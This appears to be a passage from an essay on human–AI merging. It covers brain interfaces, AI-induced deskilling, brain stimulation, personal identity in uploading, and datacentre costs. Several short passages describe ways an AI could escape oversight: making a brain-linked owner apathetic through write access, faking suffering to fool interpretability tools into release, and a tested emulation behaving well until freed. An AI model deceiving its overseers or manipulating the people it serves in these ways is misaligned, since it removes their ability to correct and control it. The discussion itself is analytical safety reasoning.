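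In a comment quoted under niplav's essay, Shulman calls the idea of creating an aligned AI through a brain-computer interface "quite dubious", because the interface would need an already aligned AI to connect to. He argues that anyone who had such an AI could ask it to build the interface later, and that if the AI isn't trustworthy, giving it read and write access to human brains is the wrong thing to do.

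niplav explains why write access would be so dangerous. People have always lived among others who tried to manipulate them by talking, and have some defences against it. They have had no such practice at resisting interference with their neurons. Restricting the AI to a few parts of the brain might not help much, because the brain isn't divided into sealed compartments. Once an AI had taken over a person, it could use them to reach more computers or a factory. (Criminals and the implant's makers could exploit the same opening.)

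An interface that only read from the brain would avoid most of this, but it would also lose most of what Sutskever wants, because the AI's understanding would again have to reach the person through the eyes and ears. niplav adds that people who inspect an AI's inner workings can be vulnerable even without an implant. An AI with enough knowledge of psychology could alter itself so that their inspection tools seemed to show it suffering from its confinement, and they might let it out.

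Shulman's point that a helpful AI would understand spoken instructions covers only communication from people to AI. Sutskever is more worried about communication from AI to people, and one medical experiment offers him some support. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses, against 74% for doctors who couldn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how doctors work with AI, describes this as the only randomised trial of its kind. The better answers were available in words, but the doctors mostly failed to benefit. An implant would help if words were too narrow a channel, but not if the doctors asked the wrong questions and distrusted good advice, and the experiment doesn't show which was the problem.

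Shulman does think brain reading could help American and Chinese leaders prove to each other that they were telling the truth about an AI treaty. They would need a reliable lie detector that both sides trusted, but nobody would have to merge with AI.

In 2021, after collecting the arguments, niplav valued interface research about 1.5 times as highly as before, but still thought other work, such as studying how AI systems work inside, was more promising. Faster interfaces would help the people making AI more powerful as much as the people making it safe. niplav also couldn't find any public explanation of what merging would consist of, which seemed worrying when a company existed to pursue it. Pugnet's manifesto is more specific in one respect. It proposes using brain recordings as training data, so that AI learns what people want directly instead of guessing from what they write. This needs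 no write access to the brain and is probably the most practical part of the plan. But the recordings would include impulses that people reject on reflection, so somebody would still have to separate those from what people want.

Sutskever and Shulman both want an aligned AI first, but they disagree about whether people should merge with it afterwards. If the AI stayed aligned through every later upgrade and change of government, the owner who said "keep it up" would lose influence but would probably live well. If its aims drifted, a merged person might notice sooner than an ordinary owner, but the AI would already have access to their brain.

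### Do people who rely on AI lose the skill to check it?

The human part of a hybrid would need some competence of its own to notice that the AI was going wrong. Colonoscopy gives an early indication of whether people keep such competence when they work with AI. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In some clinics, an AI marks suspicious spots on the screen.

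In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes how they compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth. One possible reason is that doctors look around less when software is helping them search. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on.

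The researchers didn't randomly assign examinations to "before" and "after", and the two groups of patients differed somewhat. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking for growths. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths anyway. Sánchez calls the finding a "signal", worth investigating but not established.

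A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations that found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

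| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Between the first phase and the last, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result might be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when they were tested without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it.

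A hybrid would be more like the Polish doctors, since it would never give the AI up. It might not need the lost skill for ordinary work, but it would need it to catch the AI's mistakes. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. Still, spotting a growth on a screen is a narrow visual skill, and these experiments don't measure whether people who rely on AI lose the ability to decide what they want from it.

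### What brain stimulation does to motivation

Deep brain stimulation is more relevant to that question. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered device that sends regular pulses of current. To treat Parkinson's disease, they often target the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement and has links to regions involved in emotion. Many patients move much better afterwards, but some lose interest in doing things.

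*Apathy following Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation of Subthalamic Nucleus* (Zhang, Zi and colleagues, 2022) pooled 13 studies with 340 patients, who answered questionnaires about their motivation before surgery and three to 12 months after it. Apathy scores rose by an average of 2.59 points with stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. That is a modest change, since one of the two questionnaires runs from 0 to 42 and a score of 14 or more indicates a clinical problem. Patients with electrodes in another brain region, the globus pallidus, showed no clear change, but only two small studies covered them.

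The current may not be causing the apathy. Parkinson's drugs act on dopamine, a chemical important for motivation, and doctors usually cut the dose sharply after subthalamic surgery. In the two pallidal studies, neither the dose nor apathy changed much. *The effect of deep brain stimulation on the non-motor symptoms* describes 63 patients, 34 of whom became apathetic within months of surgery, which the researchers blamed on rapid withdrawal of the drugs. But *Treatment of Apathy in Parkinson’s Disease and Implications for Underlying Pathophysiology* cites a pooled analysis in which apathy increased regardless of how much doctors reduced the drugs. It also reports that apathetic patients more often had their active electrodes in parts of the subthalamic nucleus connected to thinking than in parts connected to movement. Researchers have designed *A multicenter double-blind randomized crossover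 study* to investigate further.

Choices may be more informative than questionnaires. In *Impulse Control Disorders and Effort‐Based Decision‐Making in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, Amstutz, Petermann and colleagues (2025) offered patients small payments for squeezing a handle with varying force. Ten patients accepted 82.2% of the offers before surgery and the same share about four months after it. Another 33, who had lived with stimulation for an average of 40 months, accepted 76.6%, which wasn't significantly different. Stimulation made people decide faster but didn't clearly change how much effort they would make. Stimulating other parts of the brain may have more effect on these choices. In *Beta and theta oscillations track effort and previous reward*, stimulating the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, made patients accept more offers of this kind.

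Some changes are much more specific. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* describes a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who came to love Cash's music after surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. He enjoyed the music and felt no compulsion to listen to it. He had also become far more confident, and called himself "Mr. B. II". If hardware changed a hybrid's tastes in this way, the hybrid might welcome the change and not object to it.

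Relatives may notice things that patients don't. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, 40 patients rated themselves as less persistent after three months, and their relatives reported that the patients planned ahead less. But values may change less than temperament. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* reports that stimulation didn't significantly change what patients valued, judging by the activities they preferred.

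None of these patients was connected to an AI. The pulses carried no message, and the disease had already damaged the patients' dopamine systems. The evidence therefore doesn't show that anyone could install a chosen goal in a healthy person. It does suggest that a small brain region can influence how much a person wants to act, which supports the hope that a small human part could direct a large artificial one. But it equally suggests that an AI with write access to that region could escape its owner's control. Making the owner apathetic would be enough, because an apathetic owner would keep telling the AI to continue.

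### If the person stays in charge

If the artificial part did obey, its aims would be those of one particular human, and *We have to Upgrade* points out that many humans are awful. The post calls for any increase in intelligence to come with an increase in wisdom, including better ways to treat trauma and reduce fear, but it doesn't say how to achieve this.

Decent people might change too. niplav worries that someone who became superintelligent could get "drunk with power", or fail to cope with learning that the world was very different from what they had believed. Sotala and Yampolskiy, in a survey quoted under niplav's essay, also warn that connecting a brain to programs very unlike it could produce "cyborg values" that no ordinary human holds.

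Developers can test an AI model in thousands of invented situations before they release it. The only way to fully test how a living person would behave with a datacentre's worth of intelligence is to give it to them. An emulation is a partial exception, because engineers could enlarge a copy and watch it in a simulated world first. But they would learn little if the copy worked out that it was being tested and behaved well until they let it out.

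## Would the enlarged mind still be the same person?

Anyone who volunteers to become a datacentre-scale mind presumably hopes to still exist afterwards. Moving from living tissue to hardware might kill the person and leave a convincing replacement, or the person might survive the move and then change so much while growing that little of them remained. Someone could survive either of these changes and not the other, although people often argue about them as one problem. An emulation that stayed the size of an ordinary mind would face only the risk from the move, while a hybrid that kept its living brain would face only the risk from growth.

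### What has to continue

On the biological view, a person is a living organism, or at least a living brain, and lasts exactly as long as it does. Someone could therefore attach any amount of hardware to their brain and remain the same person, because nothing outside the living body would affect their identity. But when the brain died, the person would die too, even if nearly all of the mind's computing continued in the hardware.

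On the psychological view, survival depends on psychological continuity, so a person could in principle continue in silicon. If most of a hybrid's memories and plans had moved into the hardware, losing the living brain might be no worse than a small stroke.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people who worry about surviving have reason to care whether somebody in the future will have the right psychological links to them, not whether that person will be identical to them. Normally only one person can have those links. If two people had them, he thought, neither would be identical to the original, but the original would have lost nothing worth caring about.

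In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) adds the closest-continuer theory, which holds that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. The table shows what the four views imply for gradual replacement and for scanning, assuming the resulting emulation is conscious.

| View | Gradual replacement | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that leaves the brain alive |
|---|---|---|---|
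| Biological | Person dies at some point along the way | Person dies | Person survives in the old body |
| Psychological continuity | Person survives | Person survives | Two beings have a good claim |
| Closest continuer | Person survives | Person survives as the emulation | Person survives in the old body |
| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues twice |

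Philosophers are far from agreeing on what makes someone the same person over time. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 34% leaned towards a psychological view and 17% towards a biological one. Asked about a machine that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter, 38% leaned towards the traveller surviving and 31% towards the traveller dying. In the 2020 round of the survey, about 54% leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would kill the person, and 27% towards the view that the person would survive.

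Enthusiasts for uploading tend to believe that a person is the pattern of information processing in their brain. In *Future Minds*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2008) calls this version of the psychological view patternism. She quotes Kurzweil, who compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. He writes that neurons can last for years but exchange all their molecules within a month, so a person can hardly be a particular lump of matter. A defender of the biological view can answer that a living brain replaces its own molecules as part of staying alive, whereas somebody else would be replacing its neurons with electronics.

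### One per cent a month

In Chalmers's case for gradual replacement, engineers replace 1% of a man called Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months, no living brain is left. Dave is surely still Dave after one month. If no single month's work turns him into somebody else, the being at the end is Dave too, because if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C.

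A critic could object that one of the steps kills Dave. But Chalmers can make the steps smaller until each replaces a single neuron, and people survive losing single neurons all the time. The critic could instead say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave gradually fades away. Chalmers replies that the brain's ordinary turnover of matter might then be gradually killing everyone.

Chalmers next imagines speeding the process up. If Dave survives replacement over eight years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive it over a few hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, which amounts to destroying it and starting a copy. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, but he is unsure about instant replacement and would hesitate before trying it.

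Schneider starts from much the same procedure and reaches the opposite conclusion. She imagines an astronaut whose brain a machine scans, destroys and rebuilds on another planet. If the machine failed to destroy the original, the astronaut would still be on Earth, so the being on the planet would have to be somebody else. Whether that being is the astronaut can't depend on whether the original dies, so it isn't the astronaut even when the machine works properly. She then imagines a patient who has 1% of their neurons replaced at every visit to the doctor. After the hundredth visit, the patient's brain has the old pattern in entirely new matter, as the duplicate's does. Schneider argues that if the duplicate is a replica, so is the patient. Yet it would be absurd to say that the patient turned into a replica at 43%, for example. She concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

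Her argument is weakest where it treats the patient and the duplicate as alike. The patient's brain never stopped working, and each stage grew out of the one before, whereas the duplicate had no earlier stages. Chalmers thinks this difference gives pessimists about copying their best defence, since they can accept that a person survives gradual replacement and still deny that a scanned copy is the same person. Similarly, a ship whose owners replace every plank over the years seems to be the same ship, while one built from scratch to the same plan seems to be a new one.

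Kurzweil now appears to think that a copy would probably not be the original person but that gradual replacement would preserve identity, according to Mind Matters (2025). Mind Matters objects that both procedures preserve the pattern perfectly, so identity must consist of something else, and proposes the soul. This is a fair objection to the view that identity is only a matter of pattern. But gradual replacement also differs from copying because it is an unbroken process, and that difference doesn't require a soul.

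But relying on an unbroken process would cause trouble later. Once artificial neurons had filled Dave's skull, sending their contents to a datacentre in a single transfer would create another copy. To avoid this, he would have to insist that his thinking move across neuron by neuron, as in one version Chalmers describes, where each device passes its work to a computer by radio. Routine maintenance would still be a problem, because datacentre operators replace old chips, shift programs between machines and restore them from backups after a fault. An emulated person who believed that copying was death would have to forbid most of this work.

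### Two equal claimants

If a scanner leaves the brain unharmed, the result is two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy, and most people would probably agree. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is odd to say that DigiDave would have been Dave if the scanner had killed BioDave.

Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an excerpt from a later book by Schneider, illustrates the problem with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer him into an android. A few seconds after he lies down in the scanner, a doctor tells him he can come out. He still has the tumour, and the android gets the new life he expected. Schneider proposes adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time.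 She points out that this would ruin the company's business, because only people who wanted a replacement for themselves would buy the scan. The requirement might still permit gradual replacement of the brain inside the head, although she says it rules out uploading of any kind.

Under the closest-continuer theory, Dave can survive as DigiDave when his brain is gone. But if engineers destroy the brain and start two identical emulations from one scan, neither is closer to Dave than the other. On the usual version of the theory, he is then dead, although either emulation alone would have been him. The theory also implies that a technician who deleted one of them at the moment of waking would save Dave's life. It seems wrong that a person's survival should depend on what happens to somebody else.

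Parfit's view handles this case better than its rivals because it doesn't require picking one successor as the original person. Chalmers calls it the optimist's best reply and compares uploading to a person whose two brain hemispheres go on living in separate bodies. Walker's *Personal Identity and Uploading* offers a related answer, based on the distinction between a type and its tokens. A novel is a type and each printed copy is a token, so burning one copy doesn't destroy the novel. Walker accepts that uploading loses the token, meaning this particular instance of a person, but argues that it saves the type and may be worth that loss.

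Many people will feel that they are one particular copy of their mind, not the pattern it shares with other copies, so the survival of the pattern won't comfort them much. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* turns this into an argument against the whole project. People usually want vast enhancement for reasons that assume their own survival matters deeply, which makes sense only if identity is something beyond psychological and physical facts. But the usual case that uploading would work assumes that identity is only a pattern of those facts, so an advocate who makes both arguments has to rely on incompatible theories. A follower of Parfit could avoid this conflict by giving up the special concern for survival and wanting the enlarged mind to exist because it would carry on their work and their attachments. That is a respectable motive, but it resembles the wish to have children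 more than the wish to preserve one's own life or health.

Asking the emulation would not settle whether Dave had survived, because DigiDave would remember lying down in the scanner and report that the procedure had worked either way. Chalmers expects that, once people have friends and relatives who have gone through gradual replacement, most will regard it as survival and find the doubters faintly ridiculous. He may be right, but the friends and relatives would behave the same way if the doubters were correct.

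### A century in 37 days

Suppose the person survives the move and the emulation then runs at 1,000 times human speed. Forty years of experience would pass in about 15 days. (The detailed emulations described earlier would run at only a few tens of times human speed, even with a gigawatt of chips.) Parfit calls the direct links between a person at two different times "connections". They include remembering an experience, carrying out an old intention and still holding a belief or a love. If 98% of connections survive each year of experience, the share left after *n* years is 0.98ⁿ.

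| Years lived | Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed | Left if 98% survive each year | Left if 99.5% survive each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 hours | 98% | 99.5% |
| 40 | 15 days | 45% | 82% |
| 100 | 37 days | 13% | 61% |
| 200 | 73 days | 2% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 0.0000002% | 0.7% |

The 98% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such a rate, and the results in the last column depend heavily on it. A constant rate is also unrealistic, because some memories fade within a few years, while those that survive longer tend to persist. Suppose half of a person's connections fade at 4% a year and the other half never fade. The loss in the first year is still 2%, but after a century 51% remain instead of 13%. An emulation might also have a perfect record of its past, though this would be a rather weak connection if nobody consulted it.

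A mind can lose most of its direct connections to an earlier self without breaking the chain between them. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid described a boy who was flogged for robbing an orchard. He became a young officer who remembered the flogging, and later an old general who remembered being an officer but had forgotten the flogging. If memory determines identity, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy. Schneider uses this case against patternism. The standard fix is to require only a chain of overlapping connections, so the general counts as the boy because the officer links them. By that standard, the emulation is still the same person after 1,000 years, because each year overlaps with the next by 98%.

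Parfit thought that the direct connections mattered too, and that people could reasonably care less about a distant future self with few of them. On that view, somebody who entered the datacentre on 1 January would have good reason to care about the mind there in mid-January, but much less to care about the one there at Easter.

The sped-up emulation loses the same share of these connections per year of experience as it would at normal speed. An ordinary person who kept 98% a year from the age of 20 would have about 30% left at 80, and people don't usually describe old age as the death of the 20-year-old. The speed matters mostly to everyone else. If a man became an emulation in January, his wife would meet someone a century older before the end of February.

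The original person could also be diluted, even with perfect memory. If someone enters the datacentre with 30 years of memories and lives another 1,000 there, the human years make up about 3% of the total. Adding cortex would shrink the original's share further. The enlarged mind could keep every childhood memory and still think about them as rarely as most adults think about nursery school.

### Is this different from growing up?

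In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that becoming posthuman, meaning someone with mental or physical capacities far beyond any current human's, could be very good for the person who does it. He argues that any standard of identity strict enough to make enhancement a kind of death would do the same for growing up, since a baby also turns into a being with vastly greater abilities and almost no memory of its earlier life. We don't think it is bad for a child to grow up, and if people normally went on maturing into posthumans, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune.

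Bostrom uses the same comparison against the philosopher Walter Glannon, who held that nobody could remain one person for 200 years because memories and plans would not stretch that far. He replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him several centuries, and that old people often remember their early adulthood well. Even if a person's links to their earlier self did weaken, he thinks surviving and developing would still be better than dying.

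Bostrom lists conditions that would make the case for still being the same person strongest, though he does not claim that every transformation would preserve the person. The changes add abilities without removing old ones, and they happen gradually. The person freely chooses each step and can still use the old abilities from time to time. They keep their memories, many of their basic desires and many of their relationships, and the change fits the story they tell about their life.

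Growth to the size of a datacentre would meet some of these conditions more easily than others. Keeping old memories and abilities mostly requires storage. Whether the growth was gradual would depend on who was measuring, since a mind running at 1,000 times human speed could experience a century of change in 37 days. Relationships would suffer most. At that speed, a ten-minute chat with a friend would feel like about a week. The enlarged mind could run part of itself slowly enough to have dinner with its family, but the family might wonder how much of the mind was taking part.

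Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who has written two books against radical enhancement, rejects the comparison with childhood. In Agar (2014), *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, he notes that parents stop eight-year-olds from marrying or joining the army because the adults they will become are better judges of their lives. That makes sense for children, who are going to grow up and mostly want to. Adults who don't expect to become posthuman have no such future self to defer to. They can love a spouse or Jane Austen's novels without caring that a far cleverer being would find these things trivial. Agar doesn't think posthumans or chimpanzees are inferior, but his values give him good reason not to become either.

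A gradual change wouldn't satisfy him. He writes that dementia is terrifying if it happens overnight, but that people should also want to prevent it when it comes on slowly.

The philosopher John Danaher sets out another of Agar's arguments, about memory, in a post for IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies. Remembering is partly reconstruction, in which the brain fills in stored outlines with background knowledge and a sense of what was important. Agar suggests that when Ronald Reagan forgot having been president, Alzheimer's disease may have destroyed the background he needed to reconstruct his memories more than the memories themselves. An enhanced person would have the opposite problem, since their new abilities could make old achievements seem unimportant. Danaher was proud of having just cycled 120 kilometres, but a future self who found that easy might never bother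 to recall it. He compares enhancement to taking up smoking. A person who wants to stay healthy can't trust their future self to share that aim, because the future self will be addicted.

The memory argument is the weaker part of Agar's case. A review of his second book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls it speculative psychology and points out that enhancement could also strengthen the links between distant memories. The argument about values is harder to answer. Agar uses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people but leave their memories intact. The victims can no longer love, and they feel much better for it. So neither intact memories nor contentment shows that a change was good for the person who underwent it.

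Bostrom and Agar agree more than this suggests. Bostrom accepts that someone could have a commitment so important that becoming posthuman would be bad for them, such as a man's devotion to a wife whose dearest wish is that he stay human. Bostrom sees such people as exceptions, whereas Agar thinks nearly everyone's deepest attachments are of this kind. They differ about how much of what people love depends on being roughly human-sized, which probably varies from person to person. A mathematician who mainly wants to know whether certain conjectures are true could take that interest into a datacentre, while someone who lives for their grandchildren would have more to lose. Agar makes an exception for emergencies. Just as people may reasonably jump out of a car heading for a cliff, someone who was dying anyway could reasonably accept the risk.

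### One point of view or many?

A datacentre-scale mind would do a huge number of things at once. It might experience them all together, as a person hears the instruments of an orchestra, or it might contain thousands of separate streams of experience that cooperated well. In the second case, the original person would have become a group, and it would be unclear which member they should expect to be.

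The nearest human evidence comes from people whose surgeons cut the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. They seem much like anybody else in everyday life, but psychologists can show a picture to only one half of the brain. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, then asked him to choose related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, picked a chicken, and his left hand picked a shovel. When asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, hadn't seen the snow, so he made up a reason and apparently believed it.

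Some scientists took such results to mean that the patients had two minds. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits the evidence, because the patients are too unified to have two minds and too divided to have one. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could indicate, in speech or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, but couldn't compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto's team concluded that the patients' perception was split but their consciousness was not. Others, including Gazzaniga, have suggested that cues were passing between the hemispheres by indirect routes.

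The parts of a datacentre could be at least as well connected as two hemispheres, but connection alone may not be enough to make them one person. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head, have a bridge of tissue between their brains. Their family reports that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels, but they are still two people with different personalities.

Companies and governments show how a group can act as one without having one point of view. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who wrote a book on group agents, give examples like this one. Three judges must decide whether a man is liable for breaking a contract. He is liable only if the contract was valid and he broke it.

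| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If a court of three judges votes on each point separately and then draws the conclusion that follows from those votes, it can find a defendant liable even though two of the judges think he isn't. A mind made of many processes might decide things in the same way, and reach conclusions that no part of it had thought through.

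Philosophers disagree about whether a group could have experiences. In 1978 Ned Block imagined the people of China using radios to play the part of neurons in a single brain, and found it hard to believe that the resulting system would feel anything. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that anyone who thinks consciousness is purely physical, and who would grant it to a sufficiently odd alien, should take seriously the idea that the United States is conscious. List thinks that organisations probably lack consciousness because information is much more tightly integrated inside each member than between them. Depending on how engineers built it, a datacentre-scale mind could be integrated enough to escape List's argument, or it could be a group of separate minds that communicate very quickly.

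An enlarged mind might not know whether it was still the same person. The part of it that spoke would presumably say "I" with complete confidence, but so did a split-brain patient who was asked why his left hand had picked a picture of a shovel. He said the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed, because the hemisphere that spoke had seen only a chicken claw and not the snow scene that had prompted the choice.

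### If the larger system is not conscious

Survival also requires that the resulting mind be conscious. Functionalists think that any system with the right organisation will be conscious, whatever it is made of. Biological theorists of consciousness think that only living tissue can be. If the biological theorists are right, an emulation would talk, work and describe its feelings without experiencing anything, and a person who uploaded would be dead.

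Chalmers again uses gradual replacement to defend the functionalist side. As circuits replace neurons, consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade slowly or remain. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron would have switched it off, which is hard to believe. If it faded, the person might at some stage see only in black and white, for example, yet keep describing sunsets as before and sincerely believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience. He concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout.

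The argument assumes that each circuit does exactly what the neuron it replaced did, but real emulations would leave things out to save computing power. It also covers only the move to new hardware. An enlarged mind would be organised as no brain has ever been, so there would be no conscious original for it to match. Some theories also reject the argument's starting point. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who favour a theory in which consciousness depends on a system's physical wiring, wrote in 2015 that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain.

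Unconscious hardware would be less of a disaster for a hybrid, because most of what a brain does is unconscious already. People don't mind that they can't feel themselves working out the grammar of a sentence. The owner would still be there, and answers would come to mind without the owner knowing how. But the owner's experience would not have grown, so becoming a datacentre would feel much like being an ordinary person with very good hunches. Moving the remaining work out of the living brain a little at a time would also be dangerous, since performance would keep improving and no test could show when the last of the experience had gone.

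Somebody deciding whether to upload has to combine the two uncertainties. A person who thought an emulation had an 80% chance of being conscious, and a 60% chance of being them if it was, would put their chance of surviving at 48% (0.8 × 0.6). Those odds might appeal to Jake Sullivan, but a healthy 30-year-old should probably wait.

### What people with implants report

Some people have lived for years with a device that monitored their brain and advised them, though nobody has become a hybrid in the full sense. Beginning in 2010, surgeons in Melbourne gave 15 people with epilepsy an implant that learned to recognise the brain activity that came before their seizures. It sent its predictions to a handheld unit, which showed a coloured light and beeped. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of these people about how the device had affected their sense of themselves (*Embodiment and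 Estrangement*, 2017).

Four of the six patients felt more confident or more in control. One of them said that the device had not changed him as a person. Another patient mostly ignored it. Patient 6 said the device had seemed "like an alien at first", but she grew into it until "it was me, it became me". Patient 3 became depressed. She had never thought of herself as an epileptic, and a machine that was "always beeping and always red" made her feel that she had no control.

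A magazine feature, *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, describes two participants whose accounts closely match these. Rita Leggett had suffered seizures about once a week since she was 18. The device gave her about 15 minutes' warning, enough time to take medication, and the seizures stopped. "We became one," she said. In 2013 the company that made the device ran out of money, and surgeons removed it, although she and her husband had offered to remortgage their house to buy it. When the journalist asked her about it more than six years later, she wept and said, "I miss my device." Hannah Galvin, a former dancer, learned from her device that she was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day. She felt as though someone else were inside her head, and was enormously relieved when the device was removed.

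*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), a later paper by Gilbert and two colleagues, followed one participant through six years of interviews and describes lasting harm after the removal. It calls this the first reported case of its kind. This is a single case, and the 2017 interviews covered only six people. Gilbert and colleagues warn that such accounts can't show how accurately people perceive changes in themselves. Tubig and Gilbert note that researchers in this field often use words such as "identity", "autonomy" and "self" loosely. Leggett may have been grieving mainly for her freedom from seizures.

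Even so, her case is relevant to hybrids. The device wrote nothing into her brain and only used a light to show whether a seizure was likely, yet she came to regard it as part of herself. People would probably come to feel the same way about a datacentre that answered their questions before they had finished asking, so Urban's prediction that the owner of a hybrid would take credit for the AI's ideas is plausible. But if a warning light can produce the feeling of having merged, that feeling is poor evidence that two systems have become one mind.

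Implants can unsettle people in other ways. The magazine feature cites a 2006 French study of patients with deep brain stimulation. Within two years, 65% had seen a marriage or relationship break down and 64% wanted to leave their careers, although their intellect was unchanged. One said he felt like RoboCop, under remote control. Gilbert suspects that some of these people had built their lives around their illness, so successful treatment removed what had held their relationships together. An upgrade could presumably do the same to a marriage between two healthy people.

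The hardest practical question may be whether anyone could try enlargement and then go back. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) consider trial participants who agree in advance that surgeons will remove an implant when the study ends. Some come to depend on the device and experience it as part of their body, saying "I moved my arm" where they once said they moved the robotic arm. Zhao and Lin argue that the earlier consent was valid but may no longer settle whether to remove the device, because participants could not have known what losing it would be like. They want researchers to ask for consent again before removing it.

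A cautious volunteer might likewise agree to spend a month in the datacentre and then return to ordinary size. At 1,000 times human speed, that month would contain about 82 years. By the end, the mind would have spent most of its life enlarged, and would see the return much as Agar sees dementia. If the engineers asked again whether it wanted to return, it would very likely refuse. If they kept to the original agreement, they would be following the wishes of a person who, by the 98% rule, had already lost four-fifths of their identity.

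## What would society look like if some people became datacentres?

If companies handed over all the world's AI hardware, a few dozen people could each have a one-gigawatt datacentre to think with, while more than 8 billion others had none. The effect on society would depend heavily on how many more people could later get one, and on who owned the machines.

### Who could have one?

Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the cost closer to $30 billion. Both figures are per gigawatt of total power drawn by the site. Epoch AI's estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt of power available to the servers.

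The owner would also have to keep replacing the chips. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a site with a gigawatt of computing hardware costs about $8.5 billion a year. That falls to $7 billion if the hardware lasts seven years and rises to $13 billion if it lasts three. A person earning a 5% return would need a fortune of $170 billion to pay $8.5 billion a year.

Estimates of the world's total vary because they measure different things. Epoch AI adds up the power needed to run every AI chip sold by the end of 2025. The research firm TrendForce estimates the power capacity of AI servers in 2026, according to Yicai's *机构：预估2026年全球数据中心电力需求容量将达161GW，年增约31%* (2026). Another firm, Gartner, estimates the electricity AI servers will use, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. The table divides each total among 8.3 billion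 people.

| Estimate | World total | People who could have a gigawatt each | Equal share per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner: average use, 2026 | 20 GW | 20 | 2.4 watts |
| Epoch AI: chips sold by end of 2025 | 30 GW | 30 | 3.6 watts |
| TrendForce: capacity, 2026 | 54 GW | 54 | 6.5 watts |

Even the largest share, 6.5 watts, would power only a small light bulb. The central estimate is 420 watts per brain-equivalent, so that share would run about one sixty-fifth of a brain. On the low estimate, it would run about one and a half brains, which would be well worth having but far less than a datacentre.

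Even with more construction, few people could become datacentres. Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers in the United States to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, enough for 183 people at a gigawatt each. Giving everyone a gigawatt would take nearly 50 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A detailed emulation of ordinary size needs only 23 to 38 megawatts, but even the largest total in the table would support only 1,400 to 2,300 of them. The hardware for each emulation would cost $1 billion to $1.7 billion.

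Optimists can reply that expensive technology tends to get cheap, as mobile phones did. If the price of computing halved every two years, today's $41 billion site would cost about $39,000 in 40 years. But the richest people's machines would presumably have grown as well, so falling prices would help those who wanted a larger mind for its own sake much more than those who wanted to keep up with other people.

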